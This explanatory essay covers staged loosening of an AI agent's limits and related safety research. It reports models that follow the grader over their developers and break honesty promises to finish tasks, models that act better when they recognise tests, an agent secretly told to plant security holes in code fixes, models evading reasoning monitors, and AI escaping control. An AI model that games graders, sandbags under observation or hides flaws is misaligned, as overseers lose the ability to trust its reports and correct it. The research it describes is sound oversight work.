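In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a way to measure reward-seeking. A model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to put the two in conflict.

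In one experiment, researchers used a language model to write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour. They generated about as many in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They then trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy behaves as the grader in its own documents prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the other authority.

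If the prompt had stated the preferences, which would have been simpler, the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The setup needed two conflicting authorities because, in early trials with only one, models assumed that the others would agree with it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please.

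The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The first tests covered coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to everything in the documents.

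Another test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

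The honesty column shows a problem for anyone designing a gate. Over the course of training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Someone who tested the model only under a grader that rewards honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and wrongly concluded that training was making it more trustworthy.

The upward trend varied between tasks, and nearly all the evidence comes from coding. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions reduced the earlier model's rate of broken promises well below its original level. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. The figures also don't describe the o3 that the public used, because the one tested lacked safety training.

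Rewarding cheating seems to make the problem worse. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that had been trained to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. If the company rewards the ticket-fixing agent whenever an alert stops, however it stops, the agent may also learn to favour whatever its grader prefers in other tasks.

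### Whether models recognise a test

According to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Its similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the tests. Mowshowitz expects later Astra models to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models is weak support for that prediction.

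OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

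OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but it makes test results hard to interpret. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may be careless because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute had this problem when GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulated security exercises. The model had often considered that the targets might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this explained the attacks.

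In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

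The company could run the same comparison on its own agent, giving it old tickets in a sandbox with and without a note that an engineer will check the result. If the agent does better with the note, its record under the gate overstates how well it would behave without one. If there is no difference, the company learns less, because the agent may have recognised the sandbox in both cases.

OpenAI ran a more natural test using past work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, rebuilt the workspaces and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next step. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these runs. That is far less than in Apollo's tests but much more than the 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags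 when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced suspicion of a test. This result is not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and newer models are sometimes better at evading monitors that read their reasoning.

### Taking smaller steps

One response is to make adjacent stages so alike that the agent meets only a few new situations at a time. Before the agent handles a payment outage alone, it could diagnose outages without acting, then restart a service that one user in a hundred depends on, and then work on the main service. A wrong restart at the middle stage would affect few people and show the engineers what the agent had not learned from the test systems.

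The company can also check how well its earlier gates predicted the agent's behaviour at the next stage. Carlsmith suggests studying similar transitions on safe inputs. Suppose the agent failed on two changes in 1,000 on its own branch, and on six in 1,000 during its first month on the test systems. The failure rate tripled when the limits loosened, so the company should plan for a similar increase when the agent moves to production.

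Loosening limits in small steps works well when the agent lacks experience, but it does much less about an agent that works for approval, because two stages can be almost identical technically and still differ in whether anyone is checking. For such an agent, it is better never to remove the checking completely. Engineers who stop approving changes in advance can still review a random 10% of them afterwards. Suppose the agent gains g from a shortcut if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does. With a 10% chance of being caught, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once L exceeds 9g. If reviewers miss a fifth of the bad changes they look at, the chance falls to 8% and L has to exceed 11.5g. These reviews only deter shortcuts that the reviewers can recognise.

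### Many checks and a way back

Sam Bowman proposes a broader answer in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on aligning AI systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman accepts that developers will not understand alignment well enough in time to be sure of getting it right, and argues that they should focus on catching and correcting failures.

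Developers would train a model and examine it with many largely independent methods, such as staged temptations and tools for inspecting its internal workings. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the approximate cause, go back to a point in training before the problem arose, and try again with a changed procedure. Once the model passed, they would release it but keep monitoring it, and if they saw a serious warning, they would look for the cause again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change the plan.

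The proposal rests on the hypothesis that this loop usually ends after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that passes at the end is very likely to be sound. Bowman does not expect any single check to be reliable, but thinks half a dozen good ones together would be very hard to get past. The strength of that argument depends on whether the checks fail independently. In the table, each check on its own catches 60% of bad models.

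| Checks | Bad models that pass all of them | Chance that at least one of five bad models passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 16% | 58% |
| Six independent checks | 0.4% | 2% |
| Six checks, but one bad model in five defeats them all | 20% | 67% |

The last column shows the danger of repeated attempts, which Bowman describes as selection pressure against the checks. With only two or three checks, a few rounds could be enough to select a model that evades them. With excellent versions of all the checks, he thinks developers could plausibly go through thousands of rounds. That would require much better checks than those in the table. Six independent checks that each caught 90% of bad models would together miss one bad model in a million.

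Evaluation awareness is a reason to fear the bottom row, since a model that recognises staged tests may pass all of them. Checks on the model's internal activity help here. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't run these checks itself, so it has to rely on the developer.

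Of the replies so far, this one best addresses approval-seeking. It also helps with missing experience if monitoring catches the first bad restart before it does much harm. But it requires a timely warning and a way to reverse course. Bowman assumes in his essay that some known technique would probably expose a dangerous model before it did irreversible harm. Anthropic acknowledges in the essay that this assumption is likely to fail for systems well beyond human ability, which are among those that worry Carlsmith most.

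### Limits that never come off

A permanent limit does not require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. If the agent's database account has no right to delete, the agent can't delete a table with that account, whether out of inexperience or because nobody is looking. The limit does not prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as the rounding error in the invoices. It can also have gaps, and as an agent becomes more capable, it may find harmful uses for actions that looked harmless when the engineers wrote the rules.

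A staged trial can be acceptable even when it risks irreversible harm. Road deaths are irreversible, but driverless cars go through staged trials because society already accepts a known rate of deaths from human drivers and can compare the cars with it. A trial is impossible if a single occurrence would do more harm than anyone would accept in exchange for the information, and no rehearsal is close enough to the real thing to replace it. For the company, this applies to destroying the only copy of its customers' records and to publishing their private data. Rehearsals with invented data can reveal an incompetent or careless agent, which should never have access to the real records, but they cannot show that an agent that passes would behave the same way with the real ones. The same is true, on a much larger scale, of an AI system that could permanently escape human control, because nobody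 can grant a little of that freedom, count the failures and then decide whether to grant more.

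## Loosening limits as the agent's measured performance improves

The company will keep the ban on deleting data without a backup, but it hopes to relax the ticket-fixing agent's other limits and has to decide when. A fixed schedule sets the dates for loosening a limit in advance, regardless of how well the agent is doing. A threshold schedule loosens the limit once the agent's results are good enough. A feedback schedule keeps adjusting the limit, loosening it slightly after good results and tightening it slightly after bad ones.

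### Moving on when the agent passes a threshold

Turchetta and colleagues developed a threshold schedule called Curriculum Induction, in which a program called the teacher supervises a learning agent called the student. The teacher has a small set of limiters and uses one per stage. Each limiter has a trigger zone, the set of situations in which it intervenes, and a rule for where to put the student afterwards. The teacher periodically measures the student's average reward and how often the student needs rescuing, and it moves to the next limiter once the reward is high enough and the rescues are rare enough.

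The test needs to measure both how well the agent does its task and how often its limiter has to intervene. A ticket-fixing agent that closed every ticket without doing anything else would never need the limiter, and one that cleared every alert might be relying on the limiter to do so safely.

The teacher does not need to know how to do the task or what the student's reward is, but whoever builds the limiters has to know how the danger arises. The student stays safe while learning only if the trigger zone includes every unsafe situation and every situation from which a single action could lead to one. If a student moves one tile at a time across a grid with lakes in it, the zone only has to cover the lakes and the tiles next to them.

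For software, the trigger zone can be much larger. Once the PocketOS agent had read the file with the broad access token, it could delete the database with one command, so the trigger zone would have had to include every situation in which the agent held that token.

The student must also become safe enough to work without the teacher. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a cap on rescues ensures this:

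rescues + failures despite the teacher ≤ failures allowed without the teacher

Each term is an expected number per episode. Suppose the company can accept harm to the shared test systems on ten tickets in 1,000 once the limiter is gone. If the agent causes harm on two tickets in 1,000 despite the limiter, the limiter can be removed only if it intervenes on at most eight in 1,000. Without it, the agent could cause harm only on those two groups of tickets, which total at most ten in 1,000. The cap is cautious because some of the tickets where the limiter intervened would have turned out fine anyway.

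### Results with one limiter and with several

In the Lunar Lander experiment, the student must land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground. The student cannot sense the craft's height above the ground, so the pad is the only reliably safe place to land. Two limiters each form a funnel above the pad, one narrow and one wide. They catch the craft if it sinks below the side of the funnel, or if it comes down on the pad too fast or at a bad angle. On a map two units wide, a craft 0.1 units past the edge of the pad triggers the narrow limiter at any height below 2 units, but triggers the wide one only below 0.05 units.

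| Training | Failures in training, per student | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow limiter only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide limiter only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

Students learned quickly with the narrow limiter but soon stopped improving, because they never experienced most of the map. They learned slowly with the wide one because exploring was harder, although training was more like flying without a teacher. Switching from narrow to wide gave nearly the same final success as training without a teacher, with fewer than two failures per student instead of more than 1,200. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds, the average success rates were 89.2% with the teacher and 88.5% without, so the small gap in the table is probably noise.

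Some training failures remained because the funnels do not fully meet the condition about trigger zones. When the students flew alone at the end of training, those from the two-stage schedule failed on 10.5% of landings, compared with 7.9% for students trained without a teacher. The guarantee covers only a policy that meets the rescue cap, which the learning algorithm encourages with a penalty but does not ensure.

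The second experiment, Frozen Lake, used a ten-by-ten grid with many lakes. Each move had a one-in-five chance of going sideways instead of in the chosen direction. Two of the limiters put the student back where it was one step earlier, one when the student was next to a lake and the other when it was two tiles away. A third limiter sent the student back to the start when it was next to a lake.

| Training | Failures in training, per student | Reached the goal afterwards |
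|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3,075.6 | 76.8% |
| One step back, next to a lake | 0 | 85.0% |
| One step back, two tiles from a lake | 0 | 82.7% |
| Back to the start | 0 | 0% |
| One step back, then back to the start | 0 | 96.0% |

Students that always went back to the start never found the goal, while those that went back only one step found it but learned to rely on a second chance they would not have without the teacher. The best schedule began with one-step returns and then switched to returns to the start, so a later stage can be harsher than an earlier one. In both experiments, the later stage was more like working without a teacher.

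The company could do the same on the test systems. At first, a failed check would undo the agent's last change and let it try again. Later, a failed check would end the agent's work on the ticket with no reward, which is closer to what happens when a user finds the fault.

### Tuning the thresholds over successive students

The teacher finds its thresholds by trial and error. It trains a new student under one schedule and records the student's final performance. It then uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the schedule for the next student. The search is manageable because a schedule has only a few numbers. For the lander, these were the choice of two limiters and the two thresholds for switching between them. Frozen Lake allowed a second switch, which brought the total to seven numbers.

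Tuning took 30 students for Frozen Lake. For the lander, where results varied more, Turchetta and colleagues tried 14 schedules on ten students each. If those 140 students averaged between 1 and 3.5 failures each, as students did with a single limiter, the tuning caused between 140 and 490 failures. That is a lot, but still fewer than half as many as one student had without a teacher.

A tuned schedule can also work for other students. Turchetta and colleagues reused the lander schedule for students with noisy sensors. These students landed successfully 86.7% of the time, after about three training failures each. Without a teacher, such students succeeded 85.5% of the time, after 1,652 failures. The schedule also worked for students with a simpler neural network. This suggests the company could tune its thresholds on old tickets in a sandbox, perhaps with a cheaper model, and use them for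 the real agent. Nobody has shown that this works for language-model agents, which differ from each other far more than these students did.

### Letting the safety budget rise and fall

Curriculum Induction only moves forward, so it cannot return to a stricter limiter if the agent gets worse. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) propose Simmer, a feedback schedule that can. It starts with a strict safety budget and raises it towards a target, but lowers it again when costs overshoot.

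Simmer also shows the agent how much of its budget is left. Suppose a robot can reach a crossroads by a path that uses most of its budget or by one that uses very little. The best way to continue depends on how much budget remains, which the robot cannot work out from its position alone.

The designers choose a series of reference budgets that rises from the strict start to the target. After each round of training, Simmer makes this update:

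error = reference budget − measured cost

change = K_p × error + K_i × sum of recent errors

new budget = old budget + change

K_p sets how strongly the latest result affects the budget, and K_i sets how strongly the longer record affects it. A maximum step size limits how much the budget can rise or fall at once.

Suppose the ticket-fixing agent has a budget of 10 repair hours a week and the reference is 12. K_p is 0.2, K_i is 0.1 and the maximum step is 1.5 hours. This week the agent's mistakes took 8 hours to repair, so the error is 12 − 8 = 4. Earlier errors add up to 6, so the sum is now 10. The formula gives a change of 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.8 hours, which exceeds the maximum, so the budget rises by 1.5 to 11.5 hours.

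If mistakes take up 20 hours the following week and the reference is still 12, the error is −8 and the sum falls to 2. The change is then −1.6 + 0.2 = −1.4, and the budget drops to 10.1 hours.

The rule compares the cost with the reference, not with the current budget. An agent that spent 11 hours on a budget of 10 could still get a higher budget if the reference was 12, even though it had overspent.

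A long good record can also make the rule too slow to react. Suppose past errors add up to 60, and then a bad week has a cost of 25 hours. The error of −13 lowers the sum to 47, so the change is −2.6 + 0.1 × 47 = 2.1. The budget would go up by the maximum step even though the week's cost was more than twice the reference. Control engineers call this wind-up. The full version of Simmer counteracts it by feeding back the part of each change that the maximum step cut off. When Sootla and colleagues switched this correction off, the budget always moved by the maximum step, and violations continued without any response.

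A second version, Q-Simmer, learns when to move between budgets. It earns 2 points for lowering the budget when costs are well above it, and 2 for raising the budget when costs are well below. Q-Simmer needs less advance knowledge than the version with the formula, but it did worse in the paper's test.

### What Simmer achieved

Sootla and colleagues first tested Simmer on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles. When the limit applied to every run, both versions of Simmer reduced the number of runs that broke it, compared with the same algorithm on a constant budget. When the limit applied only to the average cost, showing the agent its remaining budget alone prevented nearly all violations, and the schedule added little.

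The larger tests used simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Here the budget rose on a fixed schedule, from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over all of training, the robots' cost per step was 22% to 30% lower than with a constant budget of 25. Their final reward was about the same on three tasks, 13% lower on one and higher on the other two.

Most of that improvement probably comes directly from the lower budgets. A robot that used its full budget in each of four equally long stages, with budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, would have an average cost of 17.5, which is 30% below the final budget. The useful finding is that the robots usually lost little by starting with a smaller budget. Sootla and colleagues note that training takes longer because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

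Simmer did not remove the burst of violations at the start of training. A stricter starting budget made the burst smaller, but Sootla and colleagues see no way to eliminate it without assuming more about the environment. A budget for the ticket-fixing agent would therefore need to operate within the built-in protections.

One later method avoids the burst by relying on a safe policy that the designers must already have, though it may perform poorly. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks its costs and switches to the safe policy before the total so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future costs exceeds the budget. With high probability, every episode stays within the budget, including the first. The agent tries riskier behaviour only in a simulation that it learns from its own experience. The ticket-fixing agent's safe policy might be to pass the ticket to an engineer,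 provided that it can do so before leaving a system half changed.

Another successor, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), turns the budget into a limit on each action, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. If the ticket-fixing agent has used 9 of its 12 repair hours by Wednesday, such a rule would stop it from making a change that could take 4 hours to repair. The rule requires an estimate, before each action, of how much of the budget that action could use.

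### Using the intervention rate as the signal

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use feedback to adjust when a limiter steps in. A simulated car learns to change lanes on a motorway, with a policy trained on a simpler road as its teacher. The safety cost rises as the car's distance from other vehicles falls below the required gap. At 25 metres per second, the required gap is 30 metres, so a gap of 15 metres has a cost of 0.5. When the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode.

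After each round of training, the threshold changes:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (reference intervention rate − recent intervention rate)

If the reference rate is 10% and the teacher has recently driven 4% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.03 and the car gets more freedom. If the teacher has driven 30% of the time, the threshold falls by 0.1. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, this method reduced the share of runs that ended in a crash by 75% and raised the average speed by 6.9%.

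The results are good, but the rule can reinforce its own changes. A higher threshold leads to fewer interventions even if the car drives no better, and the lower intervention rate then raises the threshold again. Likewise, a low threshold can cause many interventions, which lower it further. Simmer avoids this problem because a larger budget tends to bring higher costs, which slow the next increase. Huang and colleagues set a maximum threshold, which must be one the designers could accept permanently, since the rule may raise the threshold that far even if the driving does not improve.

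The company would make the same mistake if it reviewed fewer production changes whenever engineers rejected fewer of them. With fewer reviews, engineers would reject fewer changes regardless of how good the agent was. The company should base its decision on something the limit does not affect, such as the share of faulty changes in a random sample of fixed size.

### Lowering a penalty for side effects

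The limits so far depend on designers knowing which situations are dangerous. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead penalise any action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and estimate how well it could pursue each one after the action and after doing nothing:

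penalty = Σ |value of goal i after the action − value of goal i after doing nothing|

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale keeps penalties comparable between situations, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Deleting a database table would change how well the agent could achieve many goals, such as producing a report or restoring a customer's account, while fixing a typo would change almost none of them. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to make itself harder to switch off.

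In one small grid world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, and nobody can get it back out. With a suitable λ, the agent took a route that left the crate retrievable, even though nobody had told it that crates mattered. It caused side effects when λ was small, and never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

Turner and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that designers could lower the penalty weight λ until the agent becomes effective. They based this on separate runs with different fixed weights and did not test lowering λ as one agent learns. The idea is attractive because the search begins with an agent that does almost nothing. It works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful, which may not happen in every task. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that the penalty also prevented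 many side effects in much larger simulated worlds, with only one random auxiliary goal.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turn the idea into a feedback schedule. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several reviewers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty measures how much the reviewers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default. After each action, the weight changes:

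new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.015 and each harmful one raises it by 0.285, so one harmful action cancels the effect of 19 harmless ones.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm is at most α in the long run, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof requires a default action that is always harmless and reviewers whose scores distinguish every other action from it. Early on, the rate can be higher, especially if λ starts low. If λ starts just above the level at which the agent always chooses the default, the rate is at most α from the beginning, but designers rarely know that level.

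The method was tested on 300 real software issues. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each issue, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security hole in the most thorough fix. Ten reviewers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each fix, and the quickest fix served as the safe default.

| Acceptable rate of harmful fixes | Actual rate | Issues solved |
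|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but caution greatly reduced its gains. At a target of 5%, it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points between the default and the unrestricted agent. The trade-off was much better in a text adventure game, where a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of actions with no loss of reward.

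The rule also requires prompt feedback on whether each action was harmful. In the software test, the researchers knew which fixes contained a planted hole, but the company would not notice the rounding error in its invoices for four weeks, or 800 tickets. The guarantee allows for delays, but a delay of 800 tickets can add about ten percentage points to the permitted rate of harm after 8,000 tickets, or 40 weeks of work.

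A more basic limitation is that the rule keeps loosening until something harmful happens. If the target were zero, λ could never fall. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The company could therefore use it for wrong settings on the test systems but not for deletions without a backup.

### Widening the rules themselves

Some actions are dangerous only until the agent has prepared for them. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) starts with simple prohibitions and replaces them with more detailed rules as the agent learns. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, the first rule forbids the agent from touching lava. A later rule lets it cross lava if it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. A small program tracks what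 the agent has done to determine which rule applies.

Each new rule takes effect once the agent's reward under the old one levels off. The agent carries over what it learned about danger, so it starts out cautious around lava even when the new rule permits crossing it. In the grid world and in a shooting game, agents trained in stages earned about as much reward as unrestricted ones and broke the rules far less often. Agents trained only with the final, most complicated rules explored less of the grid world and broke the rules more often. Omi and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to find security flaws in code. It learned when the instructions became gradually more demanding but made no meaningful progress with only the final ones.

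The program penalises violations after they happen instead of blocking them, so this method alone would be too risky where a violation could cause irreversible harm. The company could enforce the same kind of rule with a shield, for instance by blocking every deletion from the test database until the agent has made a backup and successfully restored it.

### Choosing a schedule

| Schedule | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
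|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A good estimate of how fast the agent will learn | Loosens too early, or holds back an agent that is ready |
| Threshold | A safe limiter for every stage and enough trials for each test | Stalls at a test the agent cannot pass |
| Feedback | Frequent, prompt reports of harm that the company can afford | Swings back and forth, or drifts to an extreme |

A fixed schedule is the easiest to run and is often adequate in a simulator. *Safety Modulation* (2025) uses one that starts loose and becomes strict, because the agent's early estimates of danger are too unreliable to enforce a tight limit. On live systems, a fixed schedule cannot adjust if the agent learns slowly.

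An agent has stalled when neither its reward nor its number of rescues improves for a long time. It may need more practice, or the current limit may make the test impossible to pass. In Frozen Lake, a student that always went back to the start would never have met a threshold for reaching the goal. Engineers can check which explanation is right by trying a copy of the agent under the next limit in a sandbox. If the copy improves, the current limit is probably the obstacle.

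The limit can oscillate between two neighbouring settings while the agent's behaviour hardly changes. Q-Simmer's limit did this when the algorithm reacted to every fluctuation in cost. Smoothing the measurements helps, but Sootla and colleagues found that heavy smoothing also stopped Simmer responding to isolated violations, so they kept occurring. Learning can also be unstable close to a limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) addresses this by rewarding the agent for staying inside the limit and by gradually raising the penalty.

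Taking more measurements before each adjustment also helps keep the agent within its limits. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method broke the limit in fewer than 0.4% of cases during training when it estimated cost from only 10 episodes at a time, and never when it used 400. A standard method with a λ penalty broke the limit significantly.

Loosening a limit too early usually causes a jump in harm soon afterward. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives an example with a simulated train. With a safety budget of 0.001, the train crashed 0.3 times on average during training and earned a reward of 9.4. With a budget of 0.1, it earned 10.2 but crashed 124 times. In another version of the task, the train never crashed with either budget, so an increase that is safe in one setting may be far too large in another.

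Stages do not always help the agent learn, either. *HASARD* (2025), a set of video-game tests, found that training on easier levels first nearly tripled performance on the hardest level of one game and improved it by a third in another, with the same total training. In *CRAX* (2026), a similar approach improved results on some simulated robots but not on a simple navigation task, and the benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. Both papers made the task harder in steps rather than loosening a limiter, so they are only indirect evidence about staged limits.

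Sootla and colleagues recommend Simmer when designers know little about a new task, and Curriculum Induction when they can reuse a schedule from a similar one. For the company, the choice also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long they take to repair. On the shared test systems, it makes about two mistakes a day, and each takes three hours to repair. Mistakes this frequent provide plenty of information for a feedback schedule, so the company could adjust the cap on changes per hour to stay within a weekly limit on repair time.

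In production, the company wants fewer than one failure in 1,000 changes, or about one every ten weeks. A feedback schedule would loosen the limit week after week with hardly any evidence, and the company would find out that the limit was too loose only when a failure reached users. A threshold schedule with a separate gate for each kind of change suits production better, even though some gates will take months to pass.

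## Loosening limits as more situations are shown to be safe

Designers can widen the agent's limits as it learns about its surroundings, instead of relying on its score. The agent starts in a small "safe set" of situations that people already know to be safe. It takes measurements there, works out which neighbouring situations must also be safe, and moves into those.

### The rule for admitting a new situation

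*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this idea with an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of its applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some patterns may be painful, and nobody knows which ones in advance. But similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the search can begin close to a pattern known to be safe.

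A rover exploring rough ground is easier to picture. Suppose each place has a safety value, which is 0 at the steepest slope the rover can handle and rises as the ground gets flatter. The algorithm admits a new place s if the safe set already contains a place s′ for which:

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

- l(s′) is the lower confidence bound on the safety value at s′, a pessimistic estimate that allows for measurement error.
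- L is the fastest rate at which the safety value can change with distance. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant.
- h is the safety threshold, the lowest value the designers accept.

Let h be 0 and L be 2 per metre. The rover's measurements at s′ average 1.2 with a margin of error of 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.6. The value cannot fall by more than 2 per metre, so it stays at or above 0 for at least 0.3 metres, and the rule admits everything within that distance. If the rover takes four times as many measurements, the margin of error halves to 0.3. If the average stays the same, the lower bound rises to 0.9 and the radius to 0.45 metres.

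The rover can then drive to the edge of this circle and measure again. On flat ground, each new circle reaches well beyond the last. Near a crater, the safety values fall and the circles shrink, until the margin of error is as large as the safety value and the rover can't go any further.

SafeOpt measures the place whose value is most uncertain, choosing only among those that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best for the task. Berkenkamp (2016) extended the algorithm to several safety constraints at once, so that engineers can tune the settings of a real robot without trying unsafe ones.

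### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can try certified settings in any order, but a rover has to drive from one place to the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions. The rover must be able to reach the new place through safe places, and to return through safe places. A flat hollow fails the second condition if the rover can drive down its bank but not back up.

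Their rover always reached its target. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for robots that skid. If a move could leave the robot anywhere within 10 centimetres of its target, that whole area must be safe. The method also raises the safety threshold, because the ground between two safe points may be less safe than either. With L at 2 per metre and steps of 0.3 metres, the midpoint is 0.15 metres from each end, so its safety value could be 0.3 lower. Both ends therefore need a value of at least 0.3.

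Most of these methods estimate safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at each place and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements. The program keeps a few running totals for each place, so processing a new measurement takes the same time however many came before.

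Murali and colleagues tested the method on a 40-by-40-cell map of real Martian terrain, treating slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe. The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes. The new method never broke the safety limit, while the earlier one broke it once. They also report that the new method certified nearly three times as many cells as safe, but their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells on the map, so the comparison is unreliable.

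The faster method needs more measurements. If it averages all measurements within 0.1 metres and L is 2 per metre, the average may be wrong by up to 0.2 even with unlimited data. The lower bound has to allow for this error, so the safe set grows more slowly.

### Where the growth stops

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues studied how far a safe region can grow when the agent does not know exactly where its actions lead. Their agent's model lists every result each action could still have. An action is safe only if every one of these results leaves the agent able to stay safe forever.

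The algorithm repeatedly finds the largest region that is safe under the current model, then uses data from that region to cross results off the lists. This also shortens the lists for some actions just outside the region, because similar actions in similar situations must have similar results. With shorter lists, more actions count as safe, so the region grows and provides more data. Eventually the region and the model stop changing, a point Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. They proved that the region never shrinks along the way, and that it can grow only if data from inside it reveal something about the outside, which requires some limit on how abruptly results can change.

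The equilibrium may leave out much of what is truly safe. In simulation, the algorithm found 96% of the safe region for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum may have reached a true equilibrium, or the approximations that make the algorithm practical may have stopped it early. No violations occurred in any task.

In the simplest task, the agent controlled the acceleration of an object on a line while keeping its position and speed within bounds. The table shows how the result depended on the size of the area the agent knew exactly at the start and on L, which here limits how fast the outcomes of actions can change.

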